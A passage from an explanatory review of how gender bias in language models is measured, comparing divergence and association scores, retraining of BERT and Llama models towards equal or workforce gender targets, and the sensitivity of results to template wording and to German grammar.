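| 51% for the stereotypical gender | 0 | 0.04 | 2 | 0.0001 | 100% |

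Only the divergence is far from zero for the 70-30 models and close to zero for the 51-49 model. But it has no sign, so it rises with both skew and stereotype and doesn't distinguish between them. The effect size and the percentage of stereotypical leans don't reflect the skew at all, and they are as high for a trivial stereotype as for a strong one. The standard deviation doesn't reflect the skew either, and it is the same for the usual stereotypes as for reversed ones.

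Kurita and colleagues' comparison with WEAT tested only for stereotype, because its effect sizes contrast one list of words with another. Their evidence of skew comes from other results in the paper, such as BERT associating 84% of a long list of technology skills more strongly with "he" than with "she".

The measured skew depends on the list of professions. The average of +0.07 in the data from Bartl and colleagues is small partly because they chose as many female-dominated as male-dominated professions. Their balanced group is a fairer test, and its average is +0.40, though this is still only skew relative to the prior.

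### Which measure for which purpose?

Delobelle and colleagues advise against measures that rely on embeddings, because the results depend too much on which embedding the researcher extracts. They prefer to combine other measures, such as the score difference, with tests of the application itself. WEAT can still be justified when the application compares embeddings directly, as many document search and grouping systems do. Schröder and colleagues defend cosine-based measures for this reason, although they would replace WEAT with their own version. A significant WEAT result remains evidence that a particular stereotype is present, but researchers can conclude very little from a low effect size.

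CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet are useful for breadth because they cover religion, race and other characteristics that have no equivalent of "he" and "she", and their sentences are more varied than templates. They are of little use for studying individual professions, since CrowS-Pairs has only 262 pairs on gender and few of them are about any one job.

The score difference is better than divergence for finding out which professions a model associates with which gender, because it keeps the direction of the association. Its two components, one for male words and one for female words, also show which words' scores have changed. Each probe sentence has its own score, so researchers can use statistical models to separate the effect of the profession from that of the wording, as Shrestha and colleagues did for personality traits.

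The divergence is most useful when the researcher has a reason to want a particular distribution, especially an uneven one. It puts deviations for professions with very different workforces on one scale, and it gives retraining a definite goal. Shrestha and Srinivasan retrain a model towards the equal target mainly by reducing the bias score itself on the training professions.

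## What has the measure found in BERT models, before and after retraining?

Shrestha and Srinivasan applied the divergence to three masked language models: BERT-base, the larger BERT-large, and DistilBERT, a 66-million-parameter model trained in 2019 to imitate BERT with less computation. They scored each model as it was, then retrained one copy towards the equal target and another towards the workforce target, and scored the copies. All the scores come from the 45 test professions and three test templates, which they kept out of the retraining. The scores after retraining are averages of five runs with different random seeds, which set chance elements of training such as the order of the examples.

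### Before retraining

The overall divergence from the equal target is 0.032 for DistilBERT, 0.096 for BERT-base and 0.076 for BERT-large. If each model predicted the same split for every profession, these values would correspond to splits of about 67-33, 78-22 and 76-24. DistilBERT, the smallest model, is the closest to even, but BERT-large is closer to even than BERT-base despite having three times as many parameters, so bias does not consistently grow with size across these three models.

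The table breaks the scores down by group of professions. The last two rows give a Llama model with 3 billion parameters for comparison.

| Model | Target | Male-dominated | Female-dominated | Balanced | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | workforce | about 0.19 | about 0.07 | about 0.03 | about 0.11 |
| BERT-base | equal | 0.046 | 0.164 | 0.060 | 0.096 |
| BERT-base | workforce | 0.270 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.136 |
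| BERT-large | equal | 0.073 | 0.095 | 0.046 | 0.076 |
| BERT-large | workforce | 0.094 | 0.075 | 0.041 | 0.076 |
| Llama 3B | equal | 0.0004 | 0.0007 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 |
| Llama 3B | workforce | 0.199 | 0.108 | 0.001 | 0.123 |

(Some of the printed figures for DistilBERT conflict with each other. Its row is a calculation from the scores after retraining and the percentage reductions, which do agree.)

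Which professions look most biased in BERT-base depends on the target, even though the model's predictions stay the same. Female-dominated professions have the highest divergence from the equal target and the lowest from the workforce target, and the reverse is true for male-dominated professions.

On balanced professions, BERT-base has a divergence of about 0.06 under either target, which corresponds to a split of 73-27.

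BERT-base's scores also vary widely between professions. Shrestha and Srinivasan report the variance for the validation professions, which they used to choose settings. On the 13 male-dominated ones, BERT-base has a mean divergence of 0.232 from the workforce target and a standard deviation of about 0.29, compared with 0.12 for BERT-large. A profession one standard deviation above BERT-base's mean would score about 0.53. If 95% of its workers were men, the model would be predicting only about 27% men. A few professions with very wrong predictions therefore probably account for much of BERT-base's score.

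### Do the models beat an even split?

A workforce score means little without the always-even model as a baseline. The Llama model is a good stand-in for it, because its predicted distributions for these professions are within about three percentage points of 50-50. The always-even model should therefore score about the same as Llama, with a workforce divergence of roughly 0.20 on the male-dominated test professions, 0.11 on the female-dominated ones, almost zero on the balanced ones and 0.12 overall.

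Overall, BERT-base reflects the US workforce no better than the baseline does, with a divergence of 0.136. Its good result on female-dominated professions does not make up for its weaker results on the other two groups. DistilBERT does slightly better than the baseline, and only BERT-large does clearly better. On balanced professions, all three models do much worse than an even split.

### Which way do the models lean?

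The divergence has no sign, but two divergences of the same predictions from different targets can together reveal a direction. For a single profession, the formulas for the divergence imply that

workforce divergence = equal-target divergence + always-even divergence - ½ × h × d

- h is the share of men in the workforce minus 0.5.
- d is the natural logarithm of the predicted male share divided by the predicted female share.

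Both h and d are positive for a male majority and negative for a female one. In the earlier nurse example, men make up 12% of the workforce and 9% of the prediction, so h is -0.38 and d is -2.30. The formula gives 0.2767 + 0.1631 - 0.4375 = 0.0023, the same small divergence found earlier.

The last term reduces the workforce divergence if the model leans the same way as the workforce, and increases it if the model leans the opposite way. If a model leans towards men for some professions in a group and towards women for others, the last terms can cancel out, and the workforce divergence is then the sum of the other two terms.

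On male-dominated professions, that sum is about 0.046 + 0.20 = 0.246 for BERT-base. The actual score is slightly higher, at 0.270, which suggests a slight lean towards women. The gap corresponds to a predicted distribution of about 47% men. But the divergence from the equal target shows that the typical prediction is about as far from even as 70-30. Both can be true only if BERT-base leans strongly male for some of these professions and strongly female for others.

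The same calculation gives a rough average prediction for each group:

| Model | Male-dominated professions | Female-dominated professions |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 47% men | 19% men |
| BERT-large | 70% men | 30% men |

BERT-large has the stereotypical pattern, with leans of about the same size in both directions. BERT-base also distinguishes the two groups, but its predictions are shifted towards women overall. These percentages are inferred from group averages and an estimated baseline, and they give extra weight to the most lopsided professions, where h is largest. They also describe the model after the correction for the prior, so BERT-base may still give "he" a higher probability than "she" at the actual blank.

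### Why do the association scores for BERT-base lean male?

The result for male-dominated professions is surprising because Bartl and colleagues found a score difference of +0.99 for them in BERT-base, a clear lean towards men. In the study of personality, Shrestha and colleagues repeated the measurement with a statistical model that gives more weight to sentences that are more predictable to BERT. They got +1.00 for male-dominated professions, and the gender of the word explained half of the variation in the scores. For balanced professions they got +0.41, almost exactly the original result, and for female-dominated professions they got -0.83, compared with -1.18 originally. With one template and one pair of words, a score difference of +1.00 corresponds to 73% men.

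All three studies used the same version of BERT-base and the same association score, so the difference has to come from the sentences or from how the researchers combined the scores.

How the scores are combined probably matters, because the sum of ratios that Shrestha and Srinivasan use gives large increases more influence than an average of association scores does. If the female words' scores vary more than the male words', the sum can favour women even when the average favours men. Suppose the scores for each gender follow a bell curve around the averages that Bartl and colleagues found for male-dominated professions, +0.16 for male words and -0.83 for female words. With a standard deviation of 1.0 for the male words and 1.7 for the female words, the average ratio is about 1.9 for both genders, and the predicted distribution is close to 50-50.

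Such a difference in spread is plausible. Bartl and colleagues noticed that female words had more extreme scores than male words in English. They give standard deviations only for German, where scores for female words also vary more in all three groups of professions. In the male-dominated group, the standard deviation is 2.46 for female words and 2.15 for male words. That gap would move a score difference by about 0.7 towards women. However, German job titles reveal gender, so the figures may not carry over to English.

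The word lists and templates differ too. Shrestha and Srinivasan use two more pairs of gendered words, and plain sentences such as "he is a plumber" contributed to the +0.99 but not to the 0.270.

The choice of professions is a less likely explanation. The less extreme professions in the later study could weaken a male lean but would be unlikely to reverse it, since BERT-base leaned male even on the balanced professions in the earlier study. To find the cause, a researcher could compute the shares for each profession both ways on the same set of sentences.

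### Retraining with the divergence as the loss

A loss is a number that training tries to reduce. To remove bias, Shrestha and Srinivasan use the bias score itself as the loss.

Two earlier methods also used a divergence to reduce bias. In *Auto-Debias* (2022), Guo, Yang and Abbasi used the Jensen-Shannon divergence to make a model's output the same for both genders. In 2023, Woo, Nam and colleagues used the Kullback-Leibler divergence to reduce bias in stereotypical sentences while protecting the model's handling of other text.

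In each retraining step, a program inserts five or eight professions from the same group, with the 22 gendered words, into the three training templates. It computes the predicted gender distribution for each profession and its divergence from the target. Because every formula in this calculation is smooth, the program can calculate how a small change in each of the model's parameters would affect the divergence. It then adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce the divergence. Training ends when the divergence on the validation professions stops falling. Training took about four hours per model on average.

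With the equal target, this simple loss reduced the measured bias by more than 98% for every model and every group of professions. BERT-base's score fell from 0.096 to 0.00044 and BERT-large's from 0.076 to 0.00046. Both final scores are equivalent to a gender split of about 52-48.

The equal target is easy to learn because it is the same for every profession. The model only has to stop adjusting the probabilities of gendered words when a profession becomes visible. It can do this while keeping a strong general preference for "he", which this loss does not measure.

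The test is a fair check of whether the change extends to new professions and sentence frames, but not to other gendered words, because training and testing use the same 11 pairs. The retrained models might still link professions to gender through words such as "gentleman" and "lady", or through first names.

### Retraining towards the workforce

The workforce target is harder because the right answer differs between professions. The model receives the official shares for the 146 training professions but not for the 45 test professions. To do well on the test professions, it has to use what it already associates with them.

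Shrestha and Srinivasan worried that the group with the largest divergence would dominate the training. For BERT-base, the male-dominated validation professions started at 0.232 and the female-dominated ones at 0.038, so the first group would contribute about six times as much to the loss. They therefore designed a "weighted adaptive" loss, which has three parts:

1. The program keeps a running average of the divergence for each group and divides each new divergence by it. A typical batch from any group then has a loss of about 1, whether the group's divergence is large or small.
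2. Before dividing, it adds a small constant to the running average. The constant is 0.000001 for groups with a high divergence and 0.00001 for the others, and is meant to allow larger updates for the first kind of group.
3. It multiplies the result by a weight that depends on the group's average and variance. The weight should be lower for groups with erratic scores, so that the model learns from them more cautiously.

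The first part has a clear effect, but the other two should have very little at the values used in the paper. The constants are tiny compared with running averages of 0.01 to 0.3, so they would matter only if the divergence on the training professions fell almost to zero.

The weight has fixed upper and lower limits, and the formula nearly always gives a value below the lower one. For the male-dominated group, the weight is 0.95 times the running average, divided by 1 plus the variance, but never less than 0.8. BERT-base's validation figures give 0.95 × 0.232 / 1.087 = 0.20, so the weight is 0.8. The running average would have to exceed 0.84 before the weight began to vary. For the other groups, the lower limit is 1.0 and the averages are even smaller. As printed, the formula amounts to a fixed weight of 0.8 for the male-dominated group and 1.0 for the others.

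In another version, Shrestha and Srinivasan added a language-modelling loss to preserve the model's ability to predict ordinary words. They calculated this loss by hiding the words of the training probe sentences one at a time. They acknowledge that a larger collection of outside text might preserve this ability better.

The next table compares four versions of the loss. In each cell, the first figure is the reduction in overall divergence from the workforce target, and the second is the increase in language-modelling loss on a set of Wikipedia articles. A higher language-modelling loss means the model is worse at predicting hidden words.

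| Loss used in retraining | DistilBERT | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain divergence | 64%, +5% | 65%, +5% | 61%, +11% |
| Weighted adaptive | 66%, +15% | 67%, +12% | 60%, +53% |
| Weighted adaptive without the constant | 66%, +17% | 65%, +18% | 57%, +13% |
| Weighted adaptive with language-modelling loss | 60%, +5% | 67%, +7% | 65%, +22% |

Shrestha and Srinivasan recommend the last version, which reduces the divergence by 60% to 67%. But the plain divergence does nearly as well overall and usually damages the model less. For DistilBERT, it reduces the divergence more and does about the same damage. None of the four versions combines the plain divergence with the language-modelling loss, which would be the obvious competitor.

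The recommended weighted adaptive loss does better than the plain divergence in the smaller groups, but the gains are small for a much more complicated loss. On female-dominated professions, the plain divergence made BERT-base slightly worse, from 0.040 to 0.044, while the weighted adaptive loss brought it to 0.039. On balanced professions, the plain divergence reached 0.020 and the weighted adaptive loss 0.012.

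The third row also shows why the constant's effect is hard to judge. For BERT-large, removing it cut the increase in language-modelling loss from 53% to 13%. But Shrestha and Srinivasan chose the number of passes through the data separately for each version, and trained the version with the constant for six passes and the one without it for three. The extra training is more likely to have caused the larger increase than a constant of 0.00001.

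These are the reductions for each group with the recommended version:

| Model | Male-dominated | Female-dominated | Balanced | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 63% | 56% | 31% | 60% |
| BERT-base | 75% | 2% | 80% | 67% |
| BERT-large | 72% | 57% | 60% | 65% |

BERT-base barely changed on female-dominated professions, where its predictions were already close to the workforce's gender split. After retraining, its overall divergence was 0.045 and BERT-large's was 0.027. Both are far below the always-even model's roughly 0.12, so the retrained models distinguish between professions they did not see in retraining.

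A stricter baseline would be a rule that uses only a profession's group. If the rule predicted 90% men for every male-dominated profession, and the actual shares of men were spread evenly between 70% and 100%, its average divergence would be about 0.025. Retrained BERT-large scores 0.027 on this group, about as well as the rule, while retrained BERT-base scores 0.067. There is good evidence that BERT-large learned to tell male-dominated professions from others, but not that it learned how male-dominated each one is.

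The results for the separate groups also rest on few professions, only nine in the balanced group. Most of the reductions are statistically significant. Repeating the training with five seeds shows how much the outcome varies by chance in training, but not how much it would vary with a different selection of professions.

### Does retraining damage the models?

The language-modelling loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability a model assigns to the correct hidden word, averaged over many words. Before retraining, BERT-base has a loss of 0.438 on the Wikipedia articles, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 65%. Retraining towards the equal target raises the loss trivially, to 0.449, which corresponds to 64%. For BERT-large, the same retraining raises the loss from 0.888 to 0.993 and lowers the typical probability from 41% to 37%.

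(It is odd that BERT-large starts with twice the loss of BERT-base, since it is the larger model and does better on other tests. The loss is therefore safer for comparing a model with its own retrained copies than for comparing different models.)

Retraining towards the workforce distribution harms language modelling more, as the table of loss versions shows. With the recommended version, BERT-large's loss in predicting masked words rises from 0.888 to 1.080, equivalent to a fall from 41% to 34% in the (geometric) average probability it gives the correct word.

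Shrestha and Srinivasan also tested the models on GLUE, a collection of standard language tasks such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether two questions mean the same thing. The average scores hardly changed. DistilBERT scored 0.79 before retraining and 0.79 or 0.80 afterwards, depending on the target, while BERT-base stayed at 0.82 and BERT-large at 0.84.

GLUE is a weak test of damage, though, because researchers fine-tune the model for each task. This extra training can repair some of the damage, and it doesn't use the layer that predicts hidden words. A model can therefore do well on GLUE after losing its ability to fill in a blank.

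### An apparently unbiased model that cannot predict words

AttenD, the method Shrestha and Srinivasan use for comparison, shows that this can happen. Gaci, Benatallah and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Debiasing Pretrained Text Encoders by Paying Attention to Paying Attention*. Attention determines how much a model draws on each of the other words when it processes a word. Gaci and colleagues found stereotypes in attention and retrained models to give all social groups equal attention.

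Shrestha and Srinivasan applied AttenD to the three models with their own training sentences. By the divergence from the equal target, it was very successful:

| Model | Divergence | Language-modelling loss |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, before retraining | 0.096 | 0.438 |
| BERT-base, retrained on the divergence | 0.00044 | 0.449 |
| BERT-base, retrained with AttenD | 0.00033 | 10.8 |
| BERT-large, before retraining | 0.076 | 0.888 |
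| BERT-large, retrained on the divergence | 0.00046 | 0.993 |
| BERT-large, retrained with AttenD | 0.0032 | 11.0 |

AttenD gives BERT-base the lowest divergence in the table, but leaves it with a language-modelling loss of 10.8, which means the model can no longer predict words. Giving each of the 30,522 tokens in BERT's vocabulary the same probability would produce a lower loss of ln(30,522), or about 10.3. After AttenD, BERT-base typically gives the correct word a probability of about 1 in 49,000.

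The low divergence does not show success, because the measure counts a model as even in every case if its probabilities no longer depend on the sentence. A researcher who looked only at the bias score would rank this model first.

Gaci and colleagues designed AttenD for text encoders, which seldom have to fill in blanks in practice. Shrestha and Srinivasan note that models keep their performance on GLUE after AttenD. A plausible explanation is that AttenD changes the model's internal representations so that the old word-prediction layer no longer fits them, while a new output layer can still learn to use them. If so, the model retains some of what it learned about language, but a measure that depends on the word-prediction layer cannot show whether the model is biased.

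This kind of failure is easier to spot with the workforce target, because a broken model scores about the same as the always-even model, around 0.12 here, rather than near zero.

### Do Llama and Qwen really have no bias?

Shrestha and Srinivasan also scored five autoregressive models, all in versions trained to follow instructions:

| Model | Equal target, all | Workforce, male-dominated | Workforce, female-dominated | Workforce, balanced | Workforce, all |
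|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.0004 | 0.199 | 0.108 | 0.001 | 0.123 |
| Llama 8B | 0.0008 | 0.181 | 0.114 | 0.001 | 0.118 |
| Llama 70B | 0.0009 | 0.185 | 0.110 | 0.001 | 0.118 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.002 | 0.164 | 0.127 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.002 | 0.169 | 0.120 | 0.001 | 0.116 |

They conclude that these models have no bias under the equal target and notable bias under the workforce target, and that size makes little difference. But the workforce result follows almost entirely from the equal-target result, because any model whose predictions are close to 50-50 will get about these workforce scores, whatever its size or training. The workforce scores mostly reflect the US labour market, and they are higher for male-dominated professions because those professions are further from an even split in the official statistics.

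The predictions may look so even only because averaging the loss over a sentence's tokens dilutes the effect of the gendered word. Shrestha and Srinivasan seem to have averaged, judging by their results. On balanced professions, Llama 3B diverges from the equal target by 0.0001, equivalent to a 51-49 split. The method does not correct autoregressive models for a general preference for one gender. Without averaging, the few most probable sentences would dominate the sum, and even a modest difference in probability between "he" and "she" would push the split well away from 51-49, so it would be a remarkable coincidence for all five models to come out nearly even.

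Other measurements also make "no bias" hard to believe. Jiang and colleagues read Qwen 7B's probabilities for "male" and "female" directly and found that, for US occupations, they differed from 50% by an average of 26 percentage points. A 76-24 split for every occupation would give a divergence of about 0.08, which is similar to BERT-large's and about 40 times the 0.002 in the table.

Averaging would also change what the retraining results for Llama mean. Shrestha and Srinivasan retrained the 3-billion and 8-billion-parameter models towards the workforce target. To save memory, they trained a small set of added parameters and left the original ones unchanged. The overall divergence fell by 54% in the smaller model, to 0.057, and by 57% in the larger one, to 0.051. Divergence for balanced professions rose, but only from 0.001 to 0.003 or 0.004. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts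 text, rose by only 1% to 3% on Wikipedia articles.

Predictions that look moderate by this measure can correspond to extreme differences in sentence probability. If the loss is an average over eight tokens, a predicted distribution of 90-10 requires the male version of a sentence to be about 43 million (9^8) times as probable as the female version. After retraining, the 8-billion-parameter model has a divergence of 0.069 on male-dominated professions, roughly what a prediction of 70% men would give, and even that would require a ratio of around a thousand to one. A model that seems to understate the male majority by this measure might therefore almost never choose the female version of a sentence.

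Shrestha and Srinivasan leave free text generation for future research. Counting the men and women in sentences the retrained models generate would show whether retraining brought the models closer to the workforce's gender distribution or pushed them far past it.

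## How much do the results depend on the wording and the language of the templates?

All the divergences for BERT come from three test templates. Shrestha and Srinivasan acknowledge that they did not test other kinds of sentence, such as ones that put the profession before the gendered word. Studies of related measures suggest that this matters, because rewording a template often changes the size of a bias score considerably and sometimes reverses its direction.

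### Rewriting a template

Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, rewrote templates from earlier studies while keeping roughly the same meaning. For example, they changed the tense or replaced a word with a synonym. A small group of specialists voted on which versions to keep.

One of their four tests applied the score difference to RoBERTa-base. The original template was a gendered word followed by "is" and a character trait, and they wrote four variants of it. The table gives the percentage of traits that RoBERTa associated more strongly with male words:

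| Template | Positive traits | Negative traits |
|---|---|---|
| "... is ..." (original) | 21.74% | 21.10% |
| "... was ..." | 66.52% | 70.96% |
| "... can be described as ..." | 6.09% | 2.74% |
| Average of the four variants | 52.50% | 55.27% |

The paper's most striking figure, a 162% increase from 21.10% to 55.27%, is easy to misread. The test concerns traits, not professions, and male and female leans balance at 50%, so the average of the variants (55.27%) is closer to even than the original (21.10%). The differences between individual variants are more troubling. RoBERTa associates most negative traits with women when the template uses "is", but with men when it uses "was".

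Counting how many traits lean each way probably exaggerates the effect of wording, because a trait's lean reverses as soon as its score difference crosses zero. A wording that shifts all the score differences slightly in one direction can reverse many traits at once. Differences between the templates' priors could easily cause such a shift. Templates that restrict the second blank to jobs may be more stable, but this experiment can't confirm that.

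Seshadri and colleagues also ran a test that did involve occupations. A model had to judge whether a sentence about a man or woman followed from the same sentence about, say, a nurse. The correct answer was always that this is unclear. The gap in accuracy between female and male words was -0.114 with the original template and +0.175 when the researchers put the sentences into the passive.

### Do templates agree with each other?

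Delobelle and colleagues tested whether different templates identify the same professions as biased. They drew 20 random sets of professions and scored BERT-base on each set with 11 templates, using measures that compare embeddings. Nine of the templates, such as "This is the ___", have almost no content of their own. If wording made no difference, the scores from these nine templates should have correlated almost perfectly. Many of the correlations were weak, and some were negative.

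The results were more consistent when Delobelle and colleagues used the embedding of the gendered word or profession instead of one for the whole sentence. The divergence doesn't use embeddings, so this choice doesn't affect it.

They also compared bias measures across five models, each measure with its own templates and word lists. The score difference correlated negatively with all three embedding-based measures (-0.14 to -0.49). Five models are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, but these results don't support treating the measures as interchangeable.

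### Sentences from Wikipedia

In *Using Natural Sentences for Understanding Biases in Language Models* (2022), Alnegheimish, Guo and Sun replaced templates with Wikipedia sentences about 893 professions. They shortened the sentences so that a pronoun could come next, as in "A silversmith is a person who crafts objects from silver where", then compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" in four sizes of GPT-2, an autoregressive model.

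Alnegheimish and colleagues measured a Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two pronouns' probabilities of 0.04 to 0.06 with the natural sentences and 0.14 to 0.19 with templates. But much of the bias in the templates had little to do with the profession, since 56% to 77% of the gap between "he" and "she" remained when they replaced the profession with "person". The remainder was mostly the model's general preference for "he", which dividing by the prior is supposed to remove. They did not make that correction, so their comparison probably overstates how much natural sentences would reduce the divergence for BERT.

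Their results for individual templates also show that some measures are more sensitive to wording than others. The average gap between the probabilities of "he" and "she" was only 0.006 for "The {profession} wanted that", because neither pronoun was a likely next word, but 0.266 for "The {profession} drove because". The ratio of "he" to "she" varied much less, from 1.5 to 4.0 across all 17 templates, which corresponds to male shares of 60% to 80%. Shrestha and Srinivasan's shares also depend on relative probabilities, so they avoid the most extreme variation. A range of 60% to 80% is still wide, however, since the divergence from an even split is 0.010 at 60% and 0.112 at 80%.

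Alnegheimish and colleagues prefer natural sentences to templates but warn against calling either method more accurate. A sentence that describes a profession's work also adds its own associations, for example with crafts or silver.

### The same model, trained again

Scores also vary for reasons unrelated to the sentence. Tang and Jiang (2022), in *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models*, measured the ratio of "he" to "she" for 923 professions in copies of BERT and RoBERTa saved at different points of training. RoBERTa's ratios kept changing even late in training, when the models had almost stopped improving at predicting words. During that period, the standard deviation of a profession's ratio over time ranged from 21% of its mean for the steadiest profession to 95% for the least steady.

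Five BERT models whose training differed only in the random seed agreed only partly about which professions were more male. The correlation between two models' ratios for the same professions was about 0.60.

A score for the published version of BERT is still valid for that version, which is the one people download. But it is weaker evidence about BERT's design or training text, and the differences between DistilBERT, BERT-base and BERT-large may partly be due to chance. Shrestha and Srinivasan's five random seeds don't measure that chance variation, because they varied only the retraining.

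Tang and Jiang also warn against relying on a prior from a single template. After the correction for the prior, the amount of fluctuation varied much more between training runs than it had before.

### Newer evidence

Templates are still the main way to measure gender bias in language models, according to *The Confidence Trap* (2026). Recent studies of wording mostly use models that answer questions, and they generally find that wording changes the size of a bias more than its direction.

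*BiAxisBias* (2026) tested eight models with five equivalent wordings. The bias score varied by 5 percentage points for the most stable model and by 14 for a Llama model, but the ranking of the models stayed mostly the same. Three different wordings changed 10.5% of the outcomes on average, while three runs of the identical prompt changed 6.3%, so more than half of the apparent effect of wording could be ordinary randomness in the answers. Such randomness can't explain differences between wordings in BERT, which gives the same probabilities every time it receives the same sentence.

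In *BanglaBBQ* (2026), a test of stereotypes in English and Bangla, GPT-4.1-mini's English score ranged from 0.264 to 0.475 over three wordings. All the scores were positive, so the direction of the bias never changed. The ranking was less reliable, as one Qwen model went from the least to the most biased of three in Bangla. (A change in the software that ran the model may have contributed.)

*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) measured how clearly models' internal representations separate demographic groups. In a Qwen model, the separation by gender fell from 8.3 to 2.8 when natural paraphrases replaced the templates. The paper advises readers to expect effects about half as large in natural text as in templates.

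Developers might also train a model to do well on a published test's exact sentences. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) tested two commercial models for this by rewording questions about places, and found no sign that the bias was weaker with the original wording. Rewording mainly changed how often GPT-6 Luna refused to answer.

None of these studies repeats the fill-in-the-blank test for professions. They make it more plausible that BERT would still favour women for nurses with a different template, but they give little reason to trust a divergence value to the second decimal place.

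### Treating templates as a sample

Shrestha and colleagues proposed a statistical remedy in their study of personality. They argue that any set of templates is only a sample of the sentences a researcher could have used, and that the same is true of a list of traits or professions. Their analysis therefore separates the effect of gender from variation between templates and between words:

association score = average + gender effect + template effect + word effect + error

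The gender effect is the difference between male and female scores. The analysis uses a mixed-effects model, which treats the template and word effects as random effects, meaning random draws from a bell curve whose width it estimates. This is meant to support conclusions about similar sentences in general, not just those in the study.

The analysis also weights each sentence by the inverse of its pseudo-perplexity, so that natural sentences count more. To calculate pseudo-perplexity, a program hides the words of a complete sentence one at a time and records the probability p that the model assigns to each original word. For a sentence of n words, the usual formula is

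pseudo-perplexity = exp(-(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ... + ln pₙ) / n)

If a model assigns the three words of a sentence probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the sentence's pseudo-perplexity is 4.6. The model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4.6 equally likely words at each blank.

The last part of the remedy is an effect size, R², which is the proportion of the variation in association scores that gender explains. Shrestha and colleagues call a result unbiased if R² is below 0.01, even if the difference is statistically significant. They count an effect as medium from 0.09 and large from 0.25.

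This is the method behind their repeat of the measurement by Bartl and colleagues. The table adds the effect size for each group:

| Professions | Original score difference | New score difference | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Female-dominated | -1.18 | -0.83 | 0.24 |
| Male-dominated | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The original conclusions hold up well. Only the result for the female-dominated group changed much, and the weights are the most likely reason. Every template and profession appears equally often with male and female words, so the random effects alone should barely change the difference between the two.

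In a second replication, with 104 nouns such as "chef" and "victim", the score difference was 0.40 but R² was only 0.06. The difference is about as large as the one for balanced professions, but it accounts for less of the total variation in scores. R² therefore reflects how varied the researcher's sentences are as well as the model's bias.

### What the remedy leaves out

The template effect in this analysis raises or lowers male and female scores together, so it cannot represent the main danger in a study of bias, which is a template that widens the gap between them.

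In Shrestha and colleagues' data, the results for BERT-large depended on the wording of the templates. With templates that include the word "personality", such as "my father possesses a cautious personality", the score differences were between -0.32 and +0.33, and they detected no bias. With plainer templates, such as "my father is cautious", the differences were between +1.05 and +2.50. An average over both sets of templates would not describe either set accurately. Adding a random slope, a standard extension of the statistical model, would let the gender effect vary from template to template.

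The weights are also affected by the bias being measured. The pseudo-perplexity of "she is a nurse" includes the probability of "she", so the sentence gets more weight partly because the model associates nurses with women. A researcher could avoid this by leaving the gendered word out of the calculation.

### What a divergence score could adopt

The simplest improvement would be to publish the divergence for each template separately. A reader could then see whether the templates agree or whether one produces most of the score.

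The next step would be to calculate an interval for the score by resampling the templates. A program draws templates at random, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the original set, and then recalculates the score. It does this a thousand times or more, and the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. The program could resample professions in the same way.

This does not work well with three templates. Only 27 draws are possible, and one of them consists of three copies of the template with the lowest male share for a given profession. That draw comes up 3.7% of the time, but a 95% interval cuts off only 2.5% at each end, so the interval for the male share would run from the lowest single-template result to the highest. It would show the variation that a single number leaves out, but it would be hardly more informative than a list of the three results. The method would be much more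 useful with 20 or more varied templates.

Resampling also doesn't stop random effects of wording from raising the average score. The divergence is never negative, so these effects can't cancel out across professions. Suppose a model has no overall gender lean for any profession, but the choice of templates shifts each score difference by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The average divergence from the equal target would be about 0.06, as high as BERT-base's score for balanced professions. To find out how much of a score comes from these effects, a researcher could split a larger set of templates in half and check whether each profession leans the same way in both halves.

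Finally, a researcher could fit a mixed-effects model with random slopes to the association scores, then convert the estimated differences into male and female shares. This would replace the sum of ratios, which a few extreme words or templates can dominate.

### Why the probe fails in German

Bartl and colleagues translated their English templates, gendered words and professions into German and tested a German BERT. These are the average association scores, with the English score differences for comparison:

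| Professions | Male words | Female words | German score difference | English score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male-dominated | 1.46 | 2.14 | -0.68 | +0.99 |
| Balanced | 1.36 | 2.14 | -0.78 | +0.40 |
| Female-dominated | 1.34 | 2.05 | -0.71 | -1.18 |

The German scores are nearly the same in all three groups, so they contain almost no information about which professions the model associates with men or women.

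Most German job titles have a masculine and a feminine form. A male teacher is a "Lehrer" and a female teacher a "Lehrerin". In English, "he" and "she" can both fill the blank in "[MASK] is a teacher". In German, the researcher reads the probability of "er" (he) from a sentence with "Lehrer" and that of "sie" (she) from a different sentence with "Lehrerin", so the form of the title already indicates the gender of the pronoun. A score of 2.1 means that a typical female word becomes about eight times as probable when the title is visible, and a score of 1.4 means that a typical male word becomes about four times as probable.

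Bartl and colleagues attribute the higher female scores to the feminine ending, usually "-in", added to the basic masculine form. The masculine form is a weaker clue to gender, presumably because it can also refer to people of any gender.

The divergence alone would not reveal the failure. If we convert the average score differences into shares, the model assigns men a share of about one third in every group, and the divergence from the equal target is about 0.03. This value mostly measures grammar, although it would also be believable for a mildly biased model.

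A similar effect may have influenced the French census results, where both models placed almost every occupation in the male bracket.

### What would a probe for such languages need?

Most importantly, the job title must stay the same for men and women. This is easier in Dutch than in German, because many basic Dutch job titles are now used for both. Klein and colleagues tested "De vrouw is een directeur" ("The woman is a director") separately from the same sentence with the feminine "directrice". This separates the effect of the feminine ending from that of the stereotype.

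But a basic form is not necessarily gender-neutral. Most of these Dutch titles were originally masculine, and they tended to remain associated with men in Klein and colleagues' model, like "plumber" in the earlier example. Some titles, such as "leerkracht" (teacher), have no such history, but Klein and colleagues note that these are relatively few. Usage also varies by region, with feminine titles more common in Flanders than in the Netherlands.

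The rest of the sentence must not reveal the gender either. In German, "my" is "mein" before "brother" and "meine" before "sister", so the word before the blank is a clue whatever the profession. In *What is Your Favorite Gender, MLM?*, Yu, Kim and colleagues (2024) found that about 20% of their German sentences contained articles, adjectives or similar words that had to agree with the gendered word. They also dropped the pronoun "sie" from their word list because it has meanings other than "she".

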